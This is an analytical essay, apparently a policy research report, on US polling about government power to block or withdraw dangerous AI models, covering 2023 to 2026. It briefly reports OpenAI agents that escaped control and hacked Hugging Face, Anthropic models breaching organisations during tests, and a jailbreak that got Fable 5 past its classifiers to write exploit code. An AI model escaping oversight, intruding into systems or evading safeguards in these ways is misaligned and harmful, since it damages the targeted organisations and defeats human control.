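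A direct test would be to show an account of a real incident to a random half of a sample, then ask everyone whether the government should be able to withdraw a particular model. Because the halves were chosen at random, any difference between them beyond sampling error would be due to the account. With support already at 81%, researchers would need about 860 people in each half for an 80% chance of detecting a five-point rise, and more once they weighted the answers. They would also need to ask again weeks later, since an effect that lasts only minutes would matter little to a government.

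The question's wording would also matter. A frightening article could hardly change many answers to a question that already includes the danger as a premise, as Verasight's does. Worry may have more effect on whether people believe a government's finding of danger. An experiment could check this by first asking people how credible they consider the finding.

### Job fears

People who want restrictions may be thinking about jobs rather than dangerous models. In a March 2026 survey of 2,500 adults, CBS News (2026) found that more wanted government policy to restrict the use of AI than to promote it. People who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs were more likely to say "restrict". By May, CBS News found that 65% expected fewer jobs, 18% expected more and 17% expected no effect. When Gallup (2026) asked about the next ten years, 79% expected a reduction.

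Job fears therefore explain some of the support for restricting AI in general, but it is less clear that they explain support for blocking a dangerous model. Verasight's overall figures can't separate job fears from fears about loss of control, because similar shares were very concerned about each (47% and 46%). However, concern about job loss barely changes with age (44%, 45%, 50% and 47%, from youngest to oldest), and in every age group 71% or 72% agreed that AI would lead to fewer job opportunities. Something else must therefore account for the rise in strong support for blocking with age.

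Personal anxiety about employment was actually higher among younger people. In the youngest group, 59% felt at least some anxiety about what AI means for employment and job security, compared with 39% of the oldest, many of whom have presumably retired. Other pollsters disagree about which generation is most pessimistic about jobs. The Quinnipiac University Poll of March 2026 found that it was Generation Z, while CBS News found in May that younger people were somewhat less likely than older people to expect losses. Neither result suggests that job fears make older Americans more supportive of blocking.

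Someone who wants to protect jobs might support withdrawing a dangerous model because it would hurt AI companies, or might not care whether it is withdrawn. A pollster could find out by asking separately about a dangerous model that threatens no jobs and a safe one that would replace many workers.

### Distrust of companies

Distrust of AI companies may better explain why total support is so similar across age groups. In Verasight's survey, 53% of people under 30 thought the regulations AI companies propose are mainly meant to benefit the companies, compared with 39% of people aged 50 and over. Younger people are less afraid of losing control of AI but more suspicious of the companies that make it, and either fear or suspicion could lead someone to support a power to block models.

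This suspicion seems to have grown. In Gallup's polling, the share of adults aged 18 to 29 who expressed no trust at all rose from 29% in 2025 to 41% in 2026. In the CBS News survey in May, large majorities thought AI companies were encouraging people to use AI in order to gain power and replace human workers. Americans who doubted that government policy would ensure appropriate use were also especially likely to expect job losses. Fear for jobs, distrust of companies and distrust of government therefore overlap, so in a poll that covers only one of them, its apparent effect may partly reflect the other two.

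Lundgren and Tallberg's results count against distrust as a general explanation. Trust in technology firms was not significantly linked to agreement that AI requires regulation. It was more closely linked to views on who should write the rules. People who trusted the firms still preferred government to companies, but only slightly, and less than other people did. If Americans reason the same way, distrust may explain why they want someone other than the company to judge a model, but not why they want models checked at all.

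### Party

Party affiliation explains little of the support for specific safeguards. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 61% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans were more concerned than excited about AI. But the two parties equally supported mandatory safety tests before release, and Republicans supported national-security testing by the government more than Democrats did.

Academic studies differ on whether political ideology is linked to support for regulating AI. Lundgren and Tallberg found no link between left–right ideology and support for regulation across their seven countries. In Germany in 2023, 94% of people intending to vote for the left wanted legal requirements for AI, compared with 88% of those intending to vote for the right. That gap was small compared with the large majorities on both sides. In the United States in October 2026, few people thought either party had an advantage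 in handling AI, according to the Los Angeles Times, so most voters had no strong party line to follow.

### Caution under uncertainty

People can also support a restriction because they don't know whether a model is dangerous and don't want to find out through an accident. If a model has a chance *p* of causing serious harm of size *L*, and blocking it means giving up benefits of size *c*, then blocking it is worthwhile when *pL* > *c*. If the harm would be a thousand times as large as the benefits, any chance above 0.1% is enough. Someone who thinks that harm is very unlikely could therefore worry little about the model and still want it blocked.

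People showed a similar attitude in a survey on a different subject, AI that can have experiences such as pleasure and pain. Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) questioned a representative sample of 825 American adults in May 2024 for *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*. The median respondent put the chance that AI like this already existed at 5%, yet 85% agreed that developers should begin introducing safeguards now against potential risks and harms. That statement was vague about the risks and would be hard to disagree with. Far fewer supported a government ban on such systems, with 31% agreeing and 41% disagreeing.

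Lundgren and Tallberg's finding about unpredictability is better evidence, because they measured uncertainty separately from perceived risk. People who thought the consequences of AI were hard to predict preferred safety over innovation more strongly than people who thought the consequences were predictable. But people who see AI as unpredictable often also see it as risky, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of uncertainty from that of fear.

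Caution would explain why so many people who aren't very worried support blocking a model's release. Before release, *c* is close to zero for most respondents, so even a small perceived danger justifies blocking the model. Once people rely on a model, *c* rises, which gives only those who think the danger is slight a reason to change their minds. Worry should therefore predict support for withdrawing a popular model much better than support for blocking an unreleased one.

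## How opinion moved as models and incidents changed, 2023 to 2026

AI models became far more capable between 2023 and 2026, and in the summer of 2026 some of them broke into other organisations' computers. If perceived danger makes people want restrictions, support for them should have grown over those years. Checking this requires comparing answers to a question that one pollster has asked at least twice. Few pollsters have repeated a question about restricting AI, so much of the evidence is about how worried people are instead.

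Comparing results from different pollsters can suggest a trend that didn't occur. Rethink Priorities found 70% in favour of an AI agency modelled on the Food and Drug Administration in April 2023, but Monmouth University had asked nearly the same question less than three months earlier and found 55%. AI Impacts' *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), which the research group kept updating until 2024, lists both results. Monmouth interviewed people by phone and Rethink Priorities recruited online volunteers, which probably explains more of the gap than any change in opinion.

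Rewording a poll question can change the results as much as new models or incidents can. In early April 2023, YouGov found that 69% of people who had just read a message supporting a six-month pause on some AI development were in favour of one. About a week later, a follow-up poll with some modified questions found 58% in favour.

### Early readings

Monmouth's repeated question goes back furthest, to 2015, when 44% of Americans were worried that AI could threaten the existence of the human race. By January 2023, 55% were. The share who expected AI to do more harm than good hardly changed over the same period (42% and 41%). Stein-Perlman (2023) notes in *The public supports regulating AI for safety* that Monmouth defined AI as computers that make decisions and think much as humans do. He suggests that this rather frightening definition may have made the answers more negative than in other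 polls.

An AI Policy Institute poll of 1,040 people in June 2024 dealt more directly with blocking a model. TIME reported that 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans preferred a "careful controlled approach" to moving as fast as possible. The careful approach meant preventing the release of tools that terrorists and foreign adversaries could use. This is only one poll, but in it large majorities of both parties favored holding back dangerous tools two years before the incidents of 2026.

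In the same poll, in June 2024, 63% wanted to make it illegal to export powerful AI models to potential adversaries such as China. When the institute later asked similar questions, 63% again supported a ban in January 2025, and 64% supported export controls on AI software and hardware in June 2026. The wording changed, so the closeness of these figures may be partly coincidence, but they don't suggest growing support.

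### Two surveys seventeen months apart

In January 2025 and June 2026, the AI Policy Institute offered respondents the same three kinds of policy in pairs, the closest it came to repeating a question about restriction. Its *AIPI Toplines* (2025) gives the January results.

| Choice offered | January 2025 | June 2026 | Stricter option, among people who chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban or no regulation | 48%–18% (34% not sure) | 63%–17% (19% not sure) | 73%, then 79% |
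| Standards or no regulation | 73%–7% (20% not sure) | 78%–8% (14% not sure) | 91%, then 91% |
| Ban or standards | 20%–58% (22% not sure) | 21%–66% (13% not sure) | 26%, then 24% |

The two surveys had margins of error of ±3.5 and ±4.2 points, so a change between them has a margin of √(3.5² + 4.2²), or about ±5.5 points. Chance could explain the five-point rise in support for standards, but it can't plausibly explain the 15-point rise in support for the ban.

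Hardly anyone seems to have abandoned "no regulation", though. It lost one point, while "not sure" lost 15 and the ban gained 15. Among people who picked one of the two policies, support for the ban rose by only six points, about as much as chance could produce. When standards were also an option, a ban was no more popular in 2026 than in 2025.

Some of the fall in "not sure" may come from a change of sample, because the June survey covered likely voters and gave less weight to inattentive respondents. The institute describes its January sample only as 1,228 online respondents, and it weighted them to the 2020 election result instead of the 2024 one. But people probably also became more decided. The share of respondents with no opinion on whether AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives fell from 18% in April 2025 to 11% in March 2026 (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026, trend tables).

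The institute also changed the wording:

- In January the ban covered systems "larger" than existing ones, and in June it covered "more powerful" ones. "Larger" means little to someone who doesn't know that developers make models more capable partly by making them bigger, so the old wording may have left more people unsure.
- In January, the standards option allowed a company to release a model only after a government oversight board had certified that it had dealt with extreme risks. By June the board had gone.
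- The June version added AI that evades human control to the risks that standards would address, and dropped cyberattacks.

The oversight board is the most important of these changes because it could block a release. The 73% in January 2025 therefore chose a form of blocking over no regulation, while the 78% in June 2026 chose a milder policy. Because the policies differ, the two figures don't show a trend in support for blocking.

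The questions also came in a different order. In June, respondents chose between a ban and no regulation after being asked about losing control and offered the standards option. Because of these changes, the 15-point rise is weak evidence that people had come to favour prohibition, and better evidence that fewer were undecided.

The incidents of that summer did not cause the rise. The survey ended on 11 June, a day before the Commerce Department's order on Claude Fable 5 and a month before OpenAI's agents attacked another company.

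### Worry since 2023

Five pollsters have repeated questions about the harm AI does or might do. The recent figures below come from Pew Research Center (2026), Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), the Quinnipiac University Poll, YouGov, The Straits Times and Reuters' *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously*. Most of the 2023 figures come from AI Impacts.

| Question | Earlier readings | January to June 2026 | After July 2026 |
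|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited (Pew) | 52% (2023), 50% (2025) | 52% | None |
| AI does more harm than good (Gallup) | 40% (2023), 31% (2025) | 39% | None |
| More harm than good in daily life (Quinnipiac) | 44% (April 2025) | 55% | 53% |
| Concerned that AI could end the human race (YouGov) | 46% (April 2023) | 45% | None |
| AI could risk humankind's future (Reuters/Ipsos) | 61% (May 2023), about the same in August 2025 | None | 62% |
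| Negative effect on society (Reuters/Ipsos) | None | Below 39% from March | 36%, then 39% |

Public worry did not reliably rise as models became more capable. The AI Policy Institute cites an estimate that the length of the tasks AI systems can complete on their own has doubled about every seven months since 2019, or roughly a tenfold increase over two years. Yet between 2023 and 2025, the share of Gallup's respondents who saw more harm than good fell by nine points, and Pew's measure of worry stayed almost level. Pew's figure had jumped earlier, from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, as people were getting to know ChatGPT.

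(Pew's first reading, 37% in November 2021, used different wording. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, notes that Pew then asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs" and gave a short definition. The answer options were the same.)

Fear for human survival has changed the least. Reuters/Ipsos and YouGov each found nearly the same level of concern three years apart, though neither comparison is exact. Reuters/Ipsos surveyed all adults in 2023 and reported on registered voters in October 2026, and YouGov's samples also differed. Reuters/Ipsos polls can detect changes in opinion, since they found that the share of voters who thought the government should not use AI to choose the target of a military strike rose from 49% in August 2025 to 57% in October 2026.

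Views of AI's more ordinary effects worsened between 2025 and the spring of 2026. The share expecting more harm than good rose 11 points in Quinnipiac's polling and eight points in Gallup's. Gallup's series goes back further, and its 2026 figure only returned to the 2023 level. Concern rose just two points from June 2025 to June 2026 on Pew's question, which asks about feelings and offers "equally concerned and excited" as an answer.

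### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's escaped agents hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part.

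Other incidents became public that summer. According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had breached three organisations during tests. Pointer (2026) adds in *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* that agents from major technology firms had got into the websites of research institutions and several government agencies.

People who fear loss of control had been predicting this sort of event, but opinion barely changed after it. The share of Quinnipiac's respondents who expected more harm than good went from 55% in March to 53% in late September. Both polls used random phone numbers and live interviewers. Their margins of error (±3.3 and ±3.5 points) allow for a real change anywhere from a fall of about seven points to a rise of about three, so the event could have had an effect, but not a large one.

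Quinnipiac's question may be the wrong one for measuring the attack's effect on opinion, because it asks about people's day-to-day lives, which a break-in at a company that serves software developers hardly affects. The Reuters/Ipsos question about AI getting out of control fits the incident much better, but its answers in early October were also about the same as in August 2025 (3,526 registered voters in the October poll, margin of error ±2 points). Nobody asked the question between those two polls, so worry could have fallen after August 2025 and recovered following the attack, but there is no sign that it did.

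By the autumn, hacking was a prominent public concern about AI. When Ipsos asked 2,545 adults between 9 and 13 October about the risks of AI's growth, 73% saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems, compared with 65% for the elimination of many jobs and 33% for human extinction (ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026)). It is unclear how much the summer's news contributed, because there is no earlier Ipsos reading for comparison. In Verasight's June survey, before the attack, more people were already very concerned about large cyberattacks than about job losses or loss of control.

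None of the series that run through the summer measures support for restriction. People could have become more willing to let the government block or withdraw a model without becoming more pessimistic about AI, for example because they found a warning about a particular model more believable. Repeating Verasight's June question on blocking a release would be the most direct test.

### Warnings from company leaders

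In September the warnings came from inside AI companies. A researcher at Anthropic publicly resigned, saying that AI could be on a path to wipe out humanity. On 12 September Dario Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling for the industry to coordinate on how fast it develops AI. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed.

The September Reuters/Ipsos poll ended on the 20th, so people answered about a week after Amodei's essay. The Straits Times reports that 69% of respondents had followed the news of companies calling for a slowdown and more oversight. The poll is therefore a fair test of whether such warnings change minds quickly.

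The share who thought AI was having a negative impact on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, the highest of the seven monthly polls since the series began in March. Each poll had a margin of error of ±3 points, so chance could easily explain the rise. The record high is also weak evidence of a shift, because the latest of seven polls would have a one-in-seven chance of being the highest even if opinion had not changed.

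Quinnipiac's September poll began a few days after the Reuters/Ipsos one ended and also showed no increase in perceived harm. The AP-NORC poll in which 64% said AI was developing too fast ran from 24 to 28 September, according to Pointer. The 64% is close to Pew's 63% from February. The two questions differ too much to establish a trend, and the figures provide no evidence that the warnings had an effect.

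Reuters/Ipsos published no August figure to compare with the 55% who called a slowdown a good thing. Many people had wanted a slowdown long before the company heads did. In July 2023, 72% of voters told the AI Policy Institute and YouGov that "we should slow down" the development and deployment of AI, while 12% wanted it to go faster, according to AI Impacts. The company heads may have given respondents a more respectable reason for a view they already held.

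All of these polls were taken within about a month of the warnings. Roser's comparison of surveys, published on 16 November, includes nothing later than the Ipsos poll of 9–13 October. None of these polls would show an effect that built up slowly, or one that faded by the election.

### Job fears and party

Job fears grew during the same months that views of AI worsened, so they fit the timing of that change better than incidents or warnings do. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share of Quinnipiac University Poll respondents who expected AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56% to 70%. Among employed respondents, the share concerned that AI might make their own job obsolete rose from 21% to 30%.

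Gallup found that the share of adults who see AI as doing more harm than good rose most among those under 30, from 36% to 47%. Over the same year, the share of under-30s who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 62% to 75%.

That doesn't establish that job fears were the cause. In Quinnipiac's polls the share expecting AI to do more harm than good in education also rose, from 54% to 64%, which worry about jobs can't easily explain. People may have become more negative about AI in general, and gloomier about jobs as a result. Either way, views on regulation changed less. The share who thought the government was not doing enough to regulate AI rose from 69% to 74%, about a third of the increase in the share expecting job losses.

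Party explains more of the change in the AI Policy Institute's surveys than their toplines suggest.

| January 2025, then June 2026 | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefer a ban to no regulation | 47%, then 73% | 48%, then 60% | 48%, then 56% |
| Prefer a ban to standards | 16%, then 26% | 19%, then 19% | 25%, then 18% |
| More concerned than excited about AI | 48%, then 61% | 50%, then 55% | 53%, then 52% |

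If each party made up about a third of both samples, a change within one party has a margin of roughly nine or ten points. The Democrats' 26-point rise on the ban is far outside it, and their 13-point rise in concern is outside it too. The Republicans' eight-point rise on the ban is not. Among Republicans who chose between a ban and no regulation, the ban's share actually slipped, from 73% to 70%. (The question about concern also changed slightly. The June version mentioned "the risks" and let people say they weren't sure.)

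In the survey of 19 to 21 January 2025, around Donald Trump's inauguration, Democrats and Republicans gave almost the same answers about a ban. By June 2026 his administration had spent more than a year backing fast AI development. Some Democrats may have been reacting to that policy, or to the companies they associated with it, as much as to anything AI had done. But politics can't be the whole explanation, because in Gallup's surveys trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell most among Republicans, from 41% in 2025 to 35% in 2026.

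## How the public responded when a model was switched off

Every customer lost access to two Anthropic models for nearly three weeks because of the Commerce Department's order of June 2026. Pollsters made little use of this chance to find out what people think of a real restriction. Verasight asked people whom they trusted to judge the model's safety, but no pollster seems to have asked whether they approved of the order.

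### From launch to restoration

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on Tuesday 9 June. It also gave a small group of trusted organisations Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Fable 5's safeguards included classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each conversation and block requests that might help with a cyberattack. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it deliberately set them to block many harmless requests as well, knowing that this would annoy users.

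Researchers at Amazon found a jailbreak, a way around the safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software weaknesses and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the weakness. The government learned of their report. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received the order barring foreign nationals, including its own employees, and disabled both models for everyone.

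Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the letter gave no details of the security concern. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the administration's stated reason was fear that hostile actors could get past the safeguards and misuse the models.

Anthropic complied but objected the same day. It argued that the jailbreak was narrow and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same weaknesses without a jailbreak. It said that applying this standard to every company would "essentially halt all new model deployments". But Anthropic, which lost the most from the order, also repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, provided that a law set out a fair and transparent process. It therefore accepted the principle that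 most polls ask about.

The government had a case too. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*, Anthropic considered Mythos 5 too great a cyber risk to release publicly. If people could easily bypass Fable 5's safeguards, they might get much the same abilities. Anthropic's later tests suggest that this jailbreak didn't give people those abilities. Every model it tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code. The company had an obvious interest in that result, although it reviewed the evidence with the government and Amazon.

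On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Anthropic also trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day with the new classifier, which flagged harmless coding requests more often than the old one.

### Users, businesses and critics

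Some of the first complaints came from software developers. Willison (2026) began his blog post, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, with "Well this is nuts" and ran a script that sent the model a greeting about once a minute. The model stopped responding at 9:59 p.m. Eastern time, a little over four and a half hours after the letter arrived, and he got an error message with an instruction to use Claude Opus 4.8, an older model. Consumer coverage was lighter in tone. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic 'abruptly disables' Fable 5 and Mythos 5 following US government order* opened with "it was nice while it lasted".

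Businesses worried more about future orders than about this one. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic’s Fable model is back*, wrote that the shutdown had made customers realise that it might be unwise to depend on American frontier models for anything essential. Many companies, especially in Europe, wanted a backup. They were also discussing open models, which they could run on their own computers, but the most capable came from Chinese companies. The law firm Greenberg Traurig wrote in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that the order meant developers and their customers should consider whether they needed to check users' nationality.

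Other critics saw a conflict with the administration's own plans. Axios noted during the shutdown, in *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026), that President Trump had set up a programme in 2025 to sell American AI systems to allies. Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes*, warned that the programme already faced other countries that were frustrated with the United States and increasingly wanted their own AI.

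Most of these objections are about how the government acted. It gave no notice, kept its reasons secret and, in Kahn's view, made up its rules as it went along. A person could agree with all of this and still want a law that lets the government withdraw dangerous models. Kahn himself expected serious trouble from AI-assisted cyberattacks.

The civil-liberties argument had come up earlier, in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. *Will the First Amendment Affect the Midterms?* (Calvert, 2026), published three days before the order, discusses Anthropic's claim that the government had punished it for its public position on safety. That free-speech argument is harder to apply to the Fable 5 order, because the government's stated reason was a flaw in the safeguards, not anything Anthropic had said. But the company and the government had been in conflict for months, and Anthropic's chief executive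 had reportedly refused requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily, so someone who already distrusted the administration had grounds to suspect another punishment.

### A model that was three days old

Losing Fable 5 was more like having a launch delayed than losing a familiar product. It had been available for only three days, so hardly anyone could have come to rely on it. Anthropic's other models kept working, and the company told customers it was trying to restore access.

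Few Americans used any version of Claude. When Verasight surveyed adults about a week into the shutdown, 51% had heard of Claude. Of those who had heard of at least one AI tool, 9% had used Claude in the previous 30 days, or about one in twelve of all adults. Anthropic described Fable 5 as a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", but that figure probably includes everyone worldwide who had access to it.

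The public could react very differently to a ban on a more widely used model. If a share *u* of the public uses a model, and a share *x* of users and a share *y* of everyone else object to its withdrawal, then *ux* + (1 − *u*)*y* of the public objects. If 70% of users and 20% of everyone else objected, which is purely a guess, about a quarter of the public would object to losing a model with Claude's reach (*u* = 9%), and more than 40% to losing one with ChatGPT's (*u* = 45%). Even if nearly every Claude user was angry in June, national opinion would hardly have moved.

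### Trust in the government and in Anthropic

Verasight asked people whom they would trust more, if they had to pick, "to determine whether the model is safe". The published wording doesn't identify "the model", so respondents probably read an introduction to the dispute that Verasight left out of its report. The introduction could have favoured either side.

| Group | Trust the US government | Trust Anthropic | Not familiar enough to say |
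|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 30% | 14% | 56% |
| Aged 18–29 | 34% | 13% | 53% |
| Aged 30–49 | 27% | 18% | 55% |
| Aged 50–64 | 28% | 12% | 60% |
| Aged 65 and over | 31% | 11% | 58% |

More respondents trusted the government than Anthropic in every age group, and the government's lead didn't come only from the president's party. Republicans favored the government by 38% to 9%. Verasight says Democrats also trusted it more than Anthropic, but the text of its article doesn't give their figures. If Republicans made up a third of the sample, the split among everyone else would have been about 26% to 17%.

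This question measures trust, not approval of the order. Someone might trust government experts more than Anthropic's and still think taking the model away from everyone was excessive, or trust Anthropic's more but think the government was right to be cautious until it had checked. People who trusted neither had no suitable answer, and some may have said they weren't familiar enough with the situation.

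People may also prefer the government to one company without having much confidence in the government. Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* reported that in a June 2026 poll, 52% of voters thought Big Tech was the greater threat to the country's future, while 47% chose big government. In 2019, 35% chose the tech companies and 58% chose the government. An administration that withdraws a model in 2026 starts from a better position with voters than it would have in 2019, but nearly half of them still see government as the greater threat.

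The most important part of Verasight's result is that 56% didn't feel able to answer. A week after the order, neither side had the trust of a third of adults. Yet 81% of the same respondents supported a federal power to block a risky release. At least 51% of adults (81 − 30) therefore supported the general power without saying they trusted the government more in this case. Most of them were probably unfamiliar with the dispute rather than opposed to the order, but the gap shows that support for a general power is weak evidence of how people view a particular use of it.

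Other polls taken during the shutdown also didn't measure approval of it. The Economist/YouGov (2026) interviewed 1,549 adult citizens from 13 to 15 June, starting the day after the order, with a margin of error of ±3.5 points. In that poll, 68% said that AI needs government regulation, 13% said it doesn't and 19% weren't sure. People who gave any of these answers could have either supported or opposed the shutdown of Fable 5.

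The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) surveyed 1,023 likely voters on 18 June (±3.9 points) and asked mostly about export controls, the legal tool the government had just used against Anthropic. In AIPI's *Export Control Crosstabs* (2026), 67% prioritized keeping powerful AI away from America's enemies, while 21% prioritized faster innovation by American companies. Similar shares of Democrats (66%) and Republicans (69%) chose security. When asked about advanced chips and technology, 64% preferred restricting sales when national security required it, and 25% preferred helping American companies sell more.

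These survey questions are about denying technology to enemies or foreign buyers, so a defender of the order, which was meant to keep a powerful model from foreigners, could cite the results. In practice, though, the order also cut off allies, foreign employees of an American company and every American customer. Voters didn't learn this from the survey, and they might have been less supportive if they had known.

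### The Pentagon dispute

A few months earlier, Anthropic had been in a dispute with the same administration over military use of Claude. In late February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company a deadline to allow broader use or lose a $200 million contract. Anthropic insisted that the military not use its technology for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. By early March the Pentagon had designated the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic had sued.

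Morning Consult surveyed 1,976 adults for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, on 25 February, before the formal designation. The margin of error was ±2 points. In ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026), 47% called penalising Anthropic government overreach and 29% called it necessary for national security. A majority (53%) said companies should be allowed to restrict how their technology is used, while 29% said they should have to give the military full access. Respondents opposed using emergency laws to force AI companies to comply by 45% to 35%.

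Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026) found a similar balance among 1,541 registered voters polled from 8 to 12 March (margin of error ±2.6 points). Asked about a company that doesn't want the military to use its software for certain purposes, 42% thought the company should decide, 17% thought the military should be able to use it anyway, and 23% wanted a compromise. After reading a description of the dispute, 47% sided with Anthropic and 31% with Hegseth.

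| Poll | Anthropic | Government | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITIF, February: is penalising the company overreach or necessary? | 47% | 29% | 39% overreach, 44% necessary (only those aware of the dispute) |
| Change Research, March: whose side are you on? | 47% | 31% | 14% Anthropic, 62% Hegseth |
| Verasight, June: whom do you trust to judge safety? | 14% | 30% | 9% Anthropic, 38% government |

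The government's reason for acting may explain why the balance changed. In February and March it wanted fewer limits on the use of AI, and in June it wanted more. Both times, the side that wanted tighter limits had more support. A May poll by YouGov and the Institute for Family Studies fits this pattern. *Voters Overwhelmingly Support White House Draft Executive Order* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that 82% of voters wanted the White House to vet AI systems for safety and only 4% were opposed. Many people who objected to the Pentagon's demands must have been willing to let the same administration check models for danger.

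Party loyalty could explain why Republicans leaned towards the government in all three polls, but it can't easily explain the Democrats' answers. In March Democrats favoured Anthropic over Hegseth by 78% to 4%, yet by June more of them trusted the government than Anthropic to judge a model's safety.

There are other explanations for the change, though. Change Research named Hegseth, whom Democrats had many reasons to dislike, while Verasight referred to "the U.S. government", which could have made respondents think of career scientists. The questions were also about different issues. People can oppose penalties against a company and still not want it to judge its own product.

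Offering a "not familiar" option also affects how many people take a side. In the ITIF survey, 56% had heard little or nothing about the Pentagon dispute, coincidentally the same share as told Verasight they weren't familiar enough with the situation. Yet 76% took a position on whether the penalties were justified, so at least 32% of adults (76 − 44) gave an opinion about a dispute they had heard little or nothing about. If Verasight had pressed people in the same way, far more would have picked a side in June, but it is unknown which side they would have picked.

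The reason given for the order probably mattered, but only a survey that gave different reasons for the same order could show how much. A safety reason also has to be believable. In May, Slingshot Strategies' *Focus Poll* (2026) found praise across party lines for Anthropic's refusal to give in to the Pentagon. A month later, people who admired the company for its caution might have found it hard to believe that it had released something reckless.

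Many people would have preferred a different judge. In the ITIF survey, 22% of people said they most trusted an independent scientific or ethics board on AI decisions, compared with 14% each for the military and AI companies. Verasight didn't offer such a board as an answer in June, and no such board had made a public finding about Fable 5.

### Models held back before release

The limited releases of Claude Mythos Preview in April and GPT-5.6 on 26 June did not remove any model the public was already using. OpenAI complied with the government's request to delay a wider release, but it called this a "short-term step" and said it didn't want government control of access to become the long-term default, according to the Center for AI Safety. The delay mainly hurt OpenAI and people waiting for the model, including security teams that could have used it to find and fix flaws. Most people had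 never tried GPT-5.6, so they had little reason to notice the delay.

### What protests by committed users reveal

The best-known protest over the loss of a widely used model was against a company's decision, not a government's. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's standard model, with GPT-5. Some users had become attached to the older model's warm manner and complained so loudly that OpenAI restored it to paying subscribers within days. Their reaction showed that people can miss a particular model even when the company offers a newer one in the same app.

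Anthropic faced a smaller backlash, from people who work in AI, when it launched Fable 5. The company had limited the model's help with developing other AI systems, and at first it didn't tell users when the limit applied. It made the limit visible after the backlash, the Center for AI Safety reports. A small group of committed users can thus get a company to change a policy quickly.

Neither episode is evidence of what the public thinks. People who love a model have more reason to post about losing it than people who never used it, so the number of complaints can't be used to estimate how many others were indifferent or pleased. The GPT-4o users also weren't responding to a finding that the model was dangerous. If independent testers had found a serious flaw, some users might have accepted the model's withdrawal and others might have fought it harder.

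Public reaction to a government blocking a widely used chatbot would be a better test. Italy came close in spring 2023, when its data-protection authority acted against ChatGPT and the service went offline there for about four weeks. But the authority was concerned about personal data and the protection of children, not dangerous capabilities, and there is no well-known poll on whether Italians approved.

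## Whether voters act on these views

An official deciding whether to restrict a model will want to know how many people would approve and how many would vote differently because of it, since a majority opinion that doesn't affect votes is easy to ignore. The midterm elections of 3 November 2026, in which Democrats won the House and the Senate, were the first good chance to measure how much AI mattered to American voters. Most of the evidence is about data centres, because candidates argued about them and some local ballots included questions about them.

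### What voters told the exit poll

Several news organisations published exit-poll results from the same survey under their own names. The polling firm SSRS ran it for a consortium that included the main television networks and the Associated Press, according to a Reuters story in The Standard's *Top takeaways from the US midterm elections*. The Associated Press's version covered about 80,000 voters in all 50 states (PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026)). Interviews at polling places are only part of the survey because many Americans vote early or by post. SSRS said its 2025 poll combined these with postal invitations, phone and text interviews, a randomly recruited panel and some opt-in respondents.

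In the exit poll, 57% of voters said AI will mostly hurt society and 24% said it will mostly help. The NBC News results in Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers* show that 23% called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a "major" factor.

Voters rated other issues much higher than data centres. Boak, Yoo and Lodhi (2026) report in *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections* that more than half of voters called government corruption crucial, slightly more than said so of the cost of living. The share who called data centres crucial was less than half the share for corruption. Nearly nine in ten called the cost of living either crucial or major, compared with 56% for data centres.

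The salience question was about AI data centres, not about AI models or their safety, so the 56% probably overstates how many people had AI safety in mind when they voted.

### How 56% and 1% can both be right

A week after the election, Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, told a Newsweek webinar that AI was "the bottom option at one percent" when his firm asked what had driven people's votes (Mills, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, 2026). That figure seems to contradict the exit poll, but Mills's account doesn't include the sample size or the wording. In an NBC News poll before the election, a similarly small share, 3%, named AI data centres as the most important issue facing the country (Reason, *It was a data center election after all*, 2026).

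The questions measured different things. Voters in the exit poll rated data centres as an issue and could call as many issues crucial as they liked. Someone worried about rent, corruption and a nearby data centre could call all three crucial. Cygnal asked for the main reason for a vote, and that person would probably have said rent. When people can name only one issue, an issue that comes second or third for millions of voters can end up with a share close to zero.

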